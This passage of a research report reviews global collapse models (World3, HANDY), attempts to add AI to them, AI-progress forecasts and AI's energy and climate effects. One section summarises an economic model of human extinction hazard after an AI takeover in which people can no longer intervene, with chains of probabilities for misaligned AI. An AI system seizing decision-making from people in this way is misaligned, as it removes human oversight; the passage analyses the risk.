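In the refitted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Population peaks a few years later than in the standard run, and pollution about 50 years later. The cause is still uncertain because the standard run and the run with doubled resources had almost the same overall error, and the algorithm's estimate of the resource stock depended on its starting value. However, all the variants that Nebel and colleagues tried overshot and collapsed.

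They also warn against drawing conclusions from the curves after the peak. World3 keeps the relationships between its variables constant, but people in a collapsing society would reorganise how they work, trade and govern. This severely limits the model's use for studying catastrophe, because most of the deaths and any recovery come after the peak.

### A collapse in four equations

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay's *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (2014) presents a model small enough to write out in full. It covers farming societies before the use of fossil fuels. The model adds wealth and inequality to the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. Commoners do all the work, and elites live off the wealth it produces.

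| Stock | Rate of change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners, *x* | *bx* − *m*ₓ*x* | Births minus deaths |
| Elites, *e* | *be* − *m*ₑ*e* | Births minus deaths |
| Nature, *y* | *γy*(*λ* − *y*) − *δxy* | Regrowth, which stops at nature's capacity *λ*, minus what commoners extract |
| Wealth, *w* | *δxy* − *c*ₓ − *c*ₑ | What commoners extract, minus what commoners and elites consume |

The birth rate *b* is constant and here the same for both groups, but the death rates *m*ₓ and *m*ₑ depend on food. When wealth is plentiful, each commoner consumes one subsistence ration and each elite consumes *κ* rations. If wealth falls below a threshold, which rises with the number of people and with *κ*, everyone's consumption shrinks by the same proportion. Anyone who gets less than one ration faces a higher risk of death.

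If *κ* is 10 and wealth falls to half the threshold, commoners get half a ration, and their death rate rises halfway from its normal level to its famine level. Elites still get five rations each and die no faster than before. They go hungry only when wealth falls below a tenth of the threshold, when commoners get less than a tenth of a ration. Even a small elite can consume most of the wealth. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) lists 100 commoners, 25 elites and a *κ* of 10 among typical starting values. With those numbers, elites consume 250 rations for every 100 consumed by commoners.

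A society in HANDY can therefore fail because it exhausts nature or because its workers starve while nature is still productive. The first kind of failure can happen without elites. Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations*, simulated an equal society at four rates of extraction. At the optimal rate, the population settled at a steady level. At two and a half times that rate, it overshot before settling, and at four times, it collapsed and recovered repeatedly. At five and a half times, nature fell to zero and never recovered, because it regrows in proportion to the amount that remains.

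Some of this literature defines "collapse" more strictly than this report does. In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, Akhavan and Yorke (2019) use "population collapse" to mean the death of all commoners and elites. They found that a society can sometimes avoid it if some elites become commoners.

Patry and colleagues also tested whether wars and natural disasters change the results. They added a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to each year's population growth and ran each case 1,000 times. When the typical shock was 3% of the population, the main patterns remained, and some societies that would have collapsed did not. At 10%, the repeated cycles disappeared, and societies either settled or collapsed. Patry and colleagues conclude that internal dynamics drive the cycles, while outside shocks hasten or delay a collapse.

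These shocks represent a nuclear war poorly because they add people as often as they remove them, and one bad year doesn't make the next any worse. A nuclear war could ruin harvests for several years after the first deaths, and neither HANDY nor World3 has an equation for that.

### Adding a finite stock to HANDY

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, from September 2026, drops the elites and adds non-renewable resources, a stock that can only shrink. Its four variables are population *x*, renewable resources *y*, reserves of finished goods *z*, and non-renewable resources, here called *q*. People extract renewable resources at the rate *hxy*/(*x* + *y*), so each person can extract at most *h* per unit of time, even when nature is abundant. Extraction of *q* follows a similar formula. The goods go into reserves, and population grows or shrinks depending on the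 reserves per person.

In the simplest case, each person consumes a fixed amount *γ*. A lasting population must eventually live on renewable resources alone, since continued extraction uses up the nonrenewable stock *q*. If *γ* is greater than *h*, people consume more than they could extract even from untouched nature, so the population dies out. A larger initial stock raises the population's peak and postpones extinction. With a very large stock, the population can look stable for a long time before it dies out.

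Extracting resources faster is not a reliable solution either, because it makes a society safer at first and then puts it in more danger. With nature's capacity set at 1, a population can last only if *h* lies between *γ* and *γ* + 1. When *γ* was 1 and *h* was 1.9, the simulated society ran out of reserves, shrank and then recovered to a steady level. When *h* was raised to 2, it had no steady level to return to and died out.

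The simulations also include late rescues. In one run with heavy extraction and consumption, the population was heading for extinction. Cutting *h* from 2.5 to 1.4 allowed nature to recover, but people still died out because they kept consuming too much. Cutting consumption at the same moment saved them, although a slightly later intervention would have failed. The society could later return to its old habits without collapsing, partly because so many people had already died. Permanent damage to nature was much harder to survive, and in one case it wiped out a population that recovered when nature could heal.

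The model's units are arbitrary, so these results can't be tied to dates. They support the point that a finite stock may delay the outcome without changing it. They also show which conditions matter in a simple world, but not how close the real world is to any of the thresholds.

### Adding AI to World3

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, researchers at the University of Toronto, tested whether World3-03 could represent a large expansion of AI. They first tried to build a separate AI sector starting in 2020, but it needed too much data and too many new equations. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, posted in October 2025, they instead changed only the persistent pollution sector.

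In the original model, long-lived pollution comes from industry and agriculture. Guliyeva and colleagues added AI as a third source. They assigned a share of world industrial output to AI and converted it into pollution using one coefficient for carbon and another for toxic electronic waste. The carbon coefficient covers both building and running data centres, and is the only place where AI's electricity use enters the model. Both coefficients fall over time as computing becomes more efficient and recycling improves, but never below a fixed floor.

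Published estimates of AI's environmental effects can differ by a factor of ten, so the researchers chose values from the middle of the range. They calculated some other values from published totals and describe these as first approximations. They left all other sectors unchanged, so any difference from the standard run comes from the added pollution. They ran both versions from 1900 to 2100 in half-year steps and reported the stock of persistent pollution and the human ecological footprint, which combines farmland, built-up land and the land needed to absorb pollution.

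| Year | Persistent pollution, compared with the standard run | Ecological footprint, compared with the standard run |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | +0.01% |
| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

With AI, pollution peaks later and about 4% higher than in the standard run, then falls more slowly. The slower fall accounts for most of the 45% difference in 2100. If pollution dropped from 100 units to 20 in the standard run and from 104 to 29 with AI, the gap would grow only from four units to nine, but it would rise from 4% to 45% of the standard run's level. The larger percentages also come from the decades after the collapse, for which Nebel and colleagues consider World3's curves uninformative.

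To show that a 4% higher peak in persistent pollution matters, Guliyeva and colleagues cite research that links each percentage point of historical carbon dioxide and methane emissions to $834 billion in losses from extreme heat. The comparison is loose because World3's persistent pollution is an abstract quantity that also includes toxic waste, so a percentage point of it doesn't correspond to a percentage point of greenhouse gases.

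The rise in pollution was certain in advance, because the researchers added a source of it. They left out AI's effects on labour productivity, industrial output, land use and resource depletion, which they say could matter at least as much as pollution. They also excluded possible benefits, such as efficiency gains in other industries, until they are proven. The study therefore can't show whether AI would hasten or delay the collapse. Pollution affects health and crop yields in World3, so the added AI could change the number of people alive, but the study doesn't report population or food.

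The choice of the standard run also matters. Resource depletion causes the collapse in that run, so the extra pollution arrives in a world that is already failing. The same addition might have a larger effect in the run with double resources, where pollution causes the collapse. Comparing the two runs would be an easy and useful next experiment.

Guliyeva and colleagues conclude that World3-03 is a viable tool for exploring how computing affects the environment, and they call their work a proof of concept, not a forecast. Their runs support this conclusion for pollution, since the effects of an added source carried through to the ecological footprint. The model remains untested with AI as a cause of economic growth or resource scarcity. To model those effects, they propose the separate sector they had to abandon, with stocks of AI capital, computing capacity and critical materials, and a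 comparison of rapid growth, regulated growth and stagnation. They also recommend moving to newer climate scenarios, because World3 has little geographic detail and few of the tipping points climate scientists now study.

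## How AI capability growth is represented

Guliyeva and colleagues set AI's share of industrial output from outside World3, so nothing else in the model could speed AI up or slow it down. Other modellers let AI speed up its own development, tie its development to the economy that funds it, or leave capability out and model only the danger. The choice matters when something goes wrong elsewhere in the simulation. A war that destroys half the world's chip factories should slow AI progress, but it has no effect if AI capability follows a fixed curve.

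### Fixed curves and feedback loops

A fixed curve for AI capability needs only a starting value and a growth rate, so readers can easily see what the modeller assumed. If capability doubles every year from 2026, it is 1,024 times higher in 2036, even if there is no longer enough electricity to run the AI systems.

In a feedback loop, AI does part of the research that improves AI. A modeller could adapt an equation from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of each calculation, and let *I* be investment in software research.

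growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^(*λ*)

Here *θ* is the basic productivity of research, *λ* measures how much extra investment helps, and a positive *φ* means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research, research effort rises in step with *S*, and the growth rate is *θ* × *S*^(*λ* − *φ*). This rate rises with *S* only if *λ* is larger than *φ*.

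If *λ* − *φ* is 0.2 and the first doubling of *S* takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, and *S* reaches infinity in less than eight years. This is impossible in a real system, so the modeller has to add a ceiling. If *λ* − *φ* is −0.2, the doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. These cases would be hard to distinguish with only a year or two of data.

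The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a loop of this kind called the AI Futures Model. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. The model reaches this milestone at a threshold of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they first set the threshold from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. They acknowledge that it is unclear what length an automated coder would need to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

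### GATE and the economics of automation

In GATE, investment in chips, factories and research raises effective compute, which lets AI perform a larger share of the economy's tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each task. This raises output, part of which is invested in more chips and research.

The model tracks hardware and software separately because better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy from then on, whereas better software also improves every chip already installed. The model also separates training an AI system, a one-off cost, from running it, which costs money every time. Extra training can partly replace running time, and vice versa. In one of the paper's examples, letting a system compute for 100 times as long has the same effect as a training run ten times larger. But a small system can't do the hardest tasks however long it runs.

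In GATE, supply bottlenecks make rapid expansion expensive, hardware wears out quickly, and energy and waste heat limit the total amount of computing. Growth is very fast despite these constraints. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI was itself surprised by how quickly and robustly explosive growth appeared. It attributes this growth to companies being able to add AI workers much faster than a population can add human ones.

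Epoch AI does not present the model's outputs as its own forecasts. About a year after the release, Epoch AI said the model had more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and optional extras that can make a run especially unstable. By then it was using the model's web interface to test whether AI could build a working copy.

GATE's structure would also make it difficult to connect to a model of war and famine. A single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, so the model can't represent an arms race between rivals. In the basic version this planner also knows the future, so a random war couldn't come as a surprise. Training mainly extends the range of tasks AI can do, which makes the model of little use for studying the years after AI can do all of them.

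### A hazard rate instead of a capability curve

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, has no capability curve. It measures time from an AI takeover, the moment when AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. The hazard rate for human extinction *t* years after the takeover is *m*(*t*). The probability of surviving to year *t* is *M*(*t*) = e^(−*A*), where *A* is the hazard added up over those *t* years. With a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, *A* is 0.5 after a century, and the probability of survival is 61%.

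Growiec and Prettner consider several forms for the hazard. In the examples below, *g* is the growth rate of consumption after the takeover and *ε*, here 0.001, measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard.

| Form of the hazard | Probability of surviving *t* years | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at *m* | e^(−*mt*) | 1/*m*, or 200 years if *m* is 0.5% |
| Certain extinction at date *T* | 1 before *T*, 0 afterwards | *T* |
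| One-off chance *p* at the takeover | 1 − *p*, however long the run | None, because survivors are never at risk again |
| Rises with the logarithm of consumption | e^(−*εgt*²/2) | √(π/2*εg*), or 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30% |
| Rises with consumption towards a ceiling of 0.5% | Falls slowly at first, then at a constant rate | About 385 years at 5% growth and 230 years at 30% |

Whether faster growth is more dangerous therefore depends on how a model represents the hazard. Growth makes no difference to a constant hazard or a fixed date. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, growing six times as fast cuts the time to extinction by a factor of about two and a half. If there is a ceiling, faster growth only makes the danger reach its maximum sooner.

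Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year. With risk aversion set to 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away, and a one-off chance of extinction only up to 0.28%. The planner would never accept a hazard that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. Lowering risk aversion to 1 makes the acceptable one-off chance about 160 times as high, at 45%, even though risk aversion describes human preferences and nothing about AI.

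This model would need a lot of work before it could drive a simulation of famine and war. It represents humanity as either alive or extinct, so it cannot represent a collapse that leaves 2 billion survivors. It also assumes that energy never limits growth, and it does not generate the date of the takeover, which must come from another source.

Growiec and Prettner treat the steps before extinction as a chain of probabilities. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, has to arrive and take over. It also has to be misaligned from the start, or fail to correct its goals later. If each step has a probability of 50%, the overall chance of extinction is 19%. It is 20% if arrival is certain, takeover and early misalignment each have a 30% chance, and later failure has a 50% chance. Despite the similar totals, the two cases would play out very differently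 in a coupled model. In the first, half of all runs never have transformative AI, so those runs also leave out its demand for electricity and its effects on rival states.

### Capability, computing power, deployment and autonomy

Many scenarios give AI a single index that rises over time. That index usually stands for at least four quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Possible measure | What it affects in a coupled model |
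|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which tasks AI can do | Benchmark scores | Speed of research, new weapons |
| Computing power | The chips available to train and run AI | Calculations per year | Use of electricity, water and metals |
| Deployment | How much work people give to AI | Revenue, number of AI agents in use | Jobs, output, dependence on AI |
| Autonomy | What AI does without human approval | Share of decisions that nobody reviews | Accidents, escalation, loss of control |

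Suppose a tenfold rise in the index comes from twice as many chips and software that is five times as efficient. A model that ties electricity to the index will multiply AI's electricity use by ten, when it should roughly double. The error grows every year. According to studies that *GATE* cites, the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, so after three years the same score takes between a fifth and a sixteenth of the computing.

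Deployment can also lag behind computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the chips under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. Revenue is a rough measure of deployment. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue growth understates growth in use when prices fall. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall by a factor of 13 a year. If revenue grew eightfold while prices fell that fast, use would have grown about a hundredfold.

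Autonomy is the hardest of the four to measure. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates the length of task that AI can complete, but its tasks come from research and software engineering, and few of them are still hard for the newest systems. They also test whether AI can work alone, not whether people let it. An agent able to do a week's work may need approval at every step, while a much simpler program may fully control a power grid. If governments banned AI from military command, autonomy would fall but the other three quantities would hardly change. A model that combined all four into a single index would have to either leave out the ban's effect or reduce electricity use too.

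### When fast AI progress begins

The 2075 study places runaway AI near 2050. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI from other sources. A survey of AI researchers gives the latest date, 2047. A model based on comparisons with the brain gives 2040, and a second model gives 2033. Forecasters on the Metaculus website gave a median of 2032 in April 2026, and two essays about rapid progress give 2027.

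Evidence from late 2026 favours the early end of that range. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

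The main measurement is a combined benchmark score, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gives 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

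The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024: Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose similarly only in late 2025, and each company sped up just once. This explanation fits the public benchmark scores well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

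How to model an acceleration in AI progress depends on its cause. If a new training method doubles the pace once, the modeller can use a steeper fixed curve, on which ten years of progress at the old rate take five. If AI research assistants caused the acceleration, the modeller needs a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up AI research, and the same progress could take much less than five years.

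In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) accept METR's view of the cause and calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers achieve, but notes that some colleagues disagree.

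Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods give similar dates partly because they share data, much of it from one company.

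AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a great deal within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found progress running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario for 2027, a figure later revised to 75%. By November, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario by METR's estimate. A coupled model should therefore treat the date as a range, with 2027 well inside it and 2050 as a late case.

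### Fast AI in a slow world

If a simulation assumes that AI will fully automate research soon, the climate and population have little time to respond before it does. At an assumed 0.25 °C of warming per decade, the world warms by only 0.05 °C if AI goes from its 2026 level to full automation in two years, compared with 0.6 °C if this takes until 2050. World3 has a 20-year delay before pollution takes effect, so pollution from AI data centres in 2027 does not affect harvests until 2047.

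The yearly time step in International Futures is also a problem. A two-year AI phase would take up only two steps, so a government in the model could respond to AI only once before the phase ended.

The arrival date of runaway AI may also reverse the order of events. If it arrives in 2050, two decades of scarcity and warming could already have weakened governments, depleted grain stocks and raised border tensions. If it arrives in 2028, governments still have their staff and grain stocks, and any damage multiplier that the modeller derived from the weakened world no longer applies. Later droughts would then strike a world that AI had already changed, where it might have improved crops and power supplies or left governments dependent on systems that fail in a crisis.

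Shortening the phase also changes the modelled risk of war. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of war is 21% over 24 years but only 2% over two, so a modeller who shortens the AI phase without changing the annual rate makes AI look ten times safer. If the danger depends on how much change states have to absorb rather than how long it takes, the chance should stay at 21%, which requires a rate of about 11% a year. METR's data can't settle which assumption is right because they cover the speed of AI progress, not how governments behave.

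AI capability may grow much faster than the infrastructure that supports it or the authority that governments give it. A company can copy new software to all its chips in a day, but it needs years to build power stations and chip factories, and governments may take longer still to hand decisions over to AI. A model that represents these quantities separately can end the capability phase in 2028 while energy demand keeps growing for another twenty years.

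## From AI growth to energy use, resource depletion and warming

The physical part of the chain rests on the claim that more AI requires more computing and therefore more electricity, and that generating this electricity uses up fuel and warms the planet. There are good data on the electricity use. Whether it leads to depletion or noticeable warming depends on how long demand keeps growing, and the models' results differ widely.

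### Electricity use now and in 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. About a third of data centres' electricity went to centres that focus on AI, according to Climate Interactive, a non-profit that builds climate simulators. The rest ran websites, cloud storage, payments and other services. Many published figures for "AI" cover all data centres.

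Electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 for all data centres and by 50% for those focused on AI. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand, with AI-focused centres tripling their use. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

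Data centres' emissions are expected to grow more slowly than their electricity use. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the outlook's figures. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 15%. In 2030, natural gas should supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union.

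### Constant growth and a finite stock

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith extend the growth of energy demand for centuries. Let *D* be the world's yearly energy demand now, *r* its growth rate and *R* the stock of fuel. Demand after *t* years is *D*e^(*rt*), and the total energy used by then is (*D*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1). The fuel runs out when this total equals *R*, which happens at

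*t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* = ln(1 + *rR*/*D*)

Because of the logarithm, a larger stock adds little time, as in World3's run with double resources. The largest stock by far is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith put it at 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to last 25 billion years at the present demand of 633 exajoules a year. If demand grows by 3% a year, *k* is 20.4 and the deuterium lasts about 680 years. If it grows by 15%, *k* is 22.0 and the deuterium lasts 147 years. Doubling the stock would add 23 years at 3% growth and less than five at 15%.

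The same method gives dates for other limits. The first row below applies the formula to the stocks of coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list, assuming these fuels supply all the world's energy.

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out | 115 | 34 |
| Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 303 | 61 |
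| Waste heat brings the planet to the boiling point of water | 333 | 67 |
| Deuterium runs out | 681 | 147 |

At 15% growth, the planet would boil 80 years before the deuterium ran out, so something else would have to stop the growth first. By the same physics, waste heat from present energy use warms the Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree. Any noticeable warming from AI in the next few decades would have to come from carbon dioxide, which the model leaves out.

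The 15% column also applies the growth rate of AI to all energy use, although data centres account for only about 0.3% of it. Nachtrieb and Smith correct this in their simulation, where AI demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%, so the deuterium lasts until 2200.

None of these limits is close on the time scale of an AI scenario. If energy use grew by 3% a year and coal, oil, gas and uranium supplied all of it, the world would use about 3.5% of those stocks by 2050. Coal makes up 90% of the total, however, and oil would run down faster, with about a fifth gone by 2050 if its production also grew by 3% a year. Depletion can also harm industry long before a resource runs out. In World3, industry declines because extraction takes a growing share of capital, whereas the formula *t* = *k*/*r* assumes that the last barrel is as easy to extract as the first.

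### When AI might match all other electricity use

Nachtrieb and Smith also say that AI is on track to use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. They start from a 1.5% share in 2024. If AI's use grows by 15% a year and all other use by 2.9%, the rate they give for recent electricity growth, the two become equal after ln(98.5/1.5)/0.121, or about 35 years, in 2059. If other use grows by 2% a year, as in their simulation, this happens in 2056.

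Parity could come earlier if the calculation starts with AI-focused data centres alone. The 1.5% covers all data centres, and the AI-focused ones are a smaller group that is growing faster. If their electricity use tripled every five years, the rate the IEA expects up to 2030, they would reach parity in about 2052. Parity at any of these dates would require the world to generate more than three times as much electricity as it does now, whereas the IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

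Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In *Feeding the Machine*, Özgün, McConnell and colleagues cite a 1999 prediction in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use nearly half of American electricity within a decade, when the actual share was a few per cent. In 2015, researchers expected data centres to triple their electricity consumption in ten years, but more efficient servers and cooling kept their share of world electricity at 1–2% through the 2010s.

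Nachtrieb and Smith say that growth could slow because of rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training AI to running it, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. But the growth rates in their model are fixed inputs, so none of these factors can affect a run.

### Five feedback loops in a climate simulator

Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management develop En-ROADS, a free simulator that shows how policies and technologies change the climate up to 2100. In 2026 they added data centres as a separate user of energy. The simulator calculates data centres' electricity use by multiplying population, economic output per person, computing per unit of output, and energy per unit of computing. Multiplying that electricity use by the carbon emitted per unit of electricity gives the data centres' emissions.

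Five feedback loops change these quantities during a run.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality and diffusion | Reinforcing | Experience makes AI more useful, so more industries adopt it |
| Direct rebound | Reinforcing | Experience makes computing cheaper, so people use more of it |
| Economic boost | Reinforcing | AI raises productivity, and a richer economy uses more computing |
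| Infrastructure cost | Balancing | The cost of buildings and equipment restrains growth, though less so as experience brings it down |
| Energy intensity | Balancing | Experience reduces the energy each computation needs, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing |

In the baseline run, data centres' electricity use rises from 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, and their emissions rise from 0.4 to 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Electricity use grows by an average of only 2.8% a year because adoption slows when AI eventually reaches industries where it is less useful. At that rate, AI would never overtake other electricity use. The model's 2026 value looks high, because the IEA's figure for 2025 would reach only about 570 TWh in 2026 even if it grew by another 17%.

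John Sterman, an MIT professor who worked on the simulator, and Jennifer Turliuk use it to estimate the effect on temperature. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that data centres now cause about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy, and that their emissions would add on the order of 0.1 °C by 2100. Very little of that warming would come soon, because warming is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions, and if the baseline emissions rise in a straight line, about a ninth of the century's total will have occurred by 2040. AI's direct contribution by then would be about 0.01 °C. The world as a whole would warm by 0.35 °C over the same period, at a rate of 0.25 °C per decade.

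### Rebound effects and carbon debt

More efficient computing does not necessarily save energy, because lower prices can lead people to do more computing. This is called the direct rebound effect. Suppose a new chip halves the energy each computation needs. If people do as much computing as before, electricity use falls by half. If they do 50% more, it falls by only a quarter, and if they do three times as much, it rises by half.

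Recent data fit this pattern. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that rate applied to all the work of AI-focused data centres in 2025, when their electricity use rose by 50%, they would have done at least 15 times as much work as the year before, measured in tasks of the same kind. Lower prices are one possible cause, but AI was also becoming more capable and investors were paying for new data centres. Some new uses, such as generating video or running an AI agent on a long task, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Sterman found that faster gains in AI efficiency hardly changed the simulated temperature in 2100.

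In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Sterman and Turliuk also consider an indirect rebound, in which AI makes the whole economy larger and people spend the extra income on goods and travel that cause emissions. En-ROADS sets this effect to zero by default. When Sterman assumed that AI eventually raises world output by 25%, warming by 2100 rose from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C. This increase is about three times the direct effect of the data centres, but it depends on the assumed 25%.

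The IEA expects a much smaller indirect effect, estimating that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Most of that growth would occur in knowledge-based services in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy. The two estimates are compatible because the IEA looks nine years ahead and Sterman more than seventy. In both analyses, energy policy matters more than the additional growth.

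Neither estimate suits a scenario in which AI makes the economy grow explosively. In the default run of GATE, the economic model of automation, world output grows by 23% in 2027. At that rate, it would take about 13 months to gain the 25% that Sterman allows for the long run. Warming would still take time. If global emissions suddenly doubled, the extra emissions would add about 0.25 °C of warming over the following decade, at the rate assumed above.

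Sterman and Turliuk's other main argument is that AI causes emissions now, while any technology it helps to invent has to go through pilot projects, financing and construction before it cuts emissions. They call the emissions in the meantime a "carbon debt", and say that even once it is repaid, "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". If AI added 0.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year for 20 years and then saved 0.6 billion tonnes a year, the debt would be repaid 30 years after the start, but the planet would have been warmer throughout, and the sea level rise from those years would not reverse.

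A breakthrough could also help the climate less than its inventors hope. Sterman simulated a world in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear power stations. Nuclear power expanded rapidly and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it displaced wind and solar farms that would otherwise have been built, so the climate benefit was negligible. The fossil fuel industry also uses AI to find and extract oil and gas more cheaply.

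### Clean power and slower construction

One reason to expect less harm is that clean power is growing quickly. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA forecasts that renewable generation will increase by about 1,000 TWh every year until 2030. Data centres will need about 500 TWh more over those five years, or a tenth of the new supply. But world electricity use is also growing by about 1,000 TWh a year, so nearly all the new renewable power will go to new demand. Without the data centres, some of that power could replace coal and gas.

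AI can also save energy by running factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. This saving is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. It is also within the range of extra demand the IEA expects from faster economic growth, so it is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall.

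These savings depend on companies and governments removing several barriers, which they have so far been slow to do. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds that only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies for open electricity data, which AI systems need for training. The delay supports Sterman and Turliuk's argument about timing, though not necessarily their pessimism about the final balance. Climate Interactive itself expects the long-term benefits to outweigh the debt.

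Construction may limit AI's demand before any of this happens. Özgün and colleagues, who work for the risk-management company DNV, built a system dynamics model of data centres that runs from 1980 to 2060. It has nine feedback loops and separates AI from general computing. The companies in the model decide how many data centres they want, and the program then calculates what fraction of them they can build:

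fraction built = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

If companies want 20 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres in a year, but the grid can supply only 10 GW and chipmakers can equip only 16 GW, the ratios of supply to demand are 0.5 for the grid and 0.8 for chips. The companies build 10 GW, and extra chips would not let them build more. The unmet demand encourages investment in the grid, which allows more construction after a delay.

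In Özgün and colleagues' base-run results for North America, data centres' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing about 4% a year. At Nachtrieb and Smith's 15%, demand would grow 190-fold over the same period. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available grid power to half and then to a quarter, AI's energy demand falls from the 2030s onwards, while general computing is unaffected. Slower progress in chip performance also reduces energy demand sharply, probably because less capable data centres earn less and companies build fewer of them.

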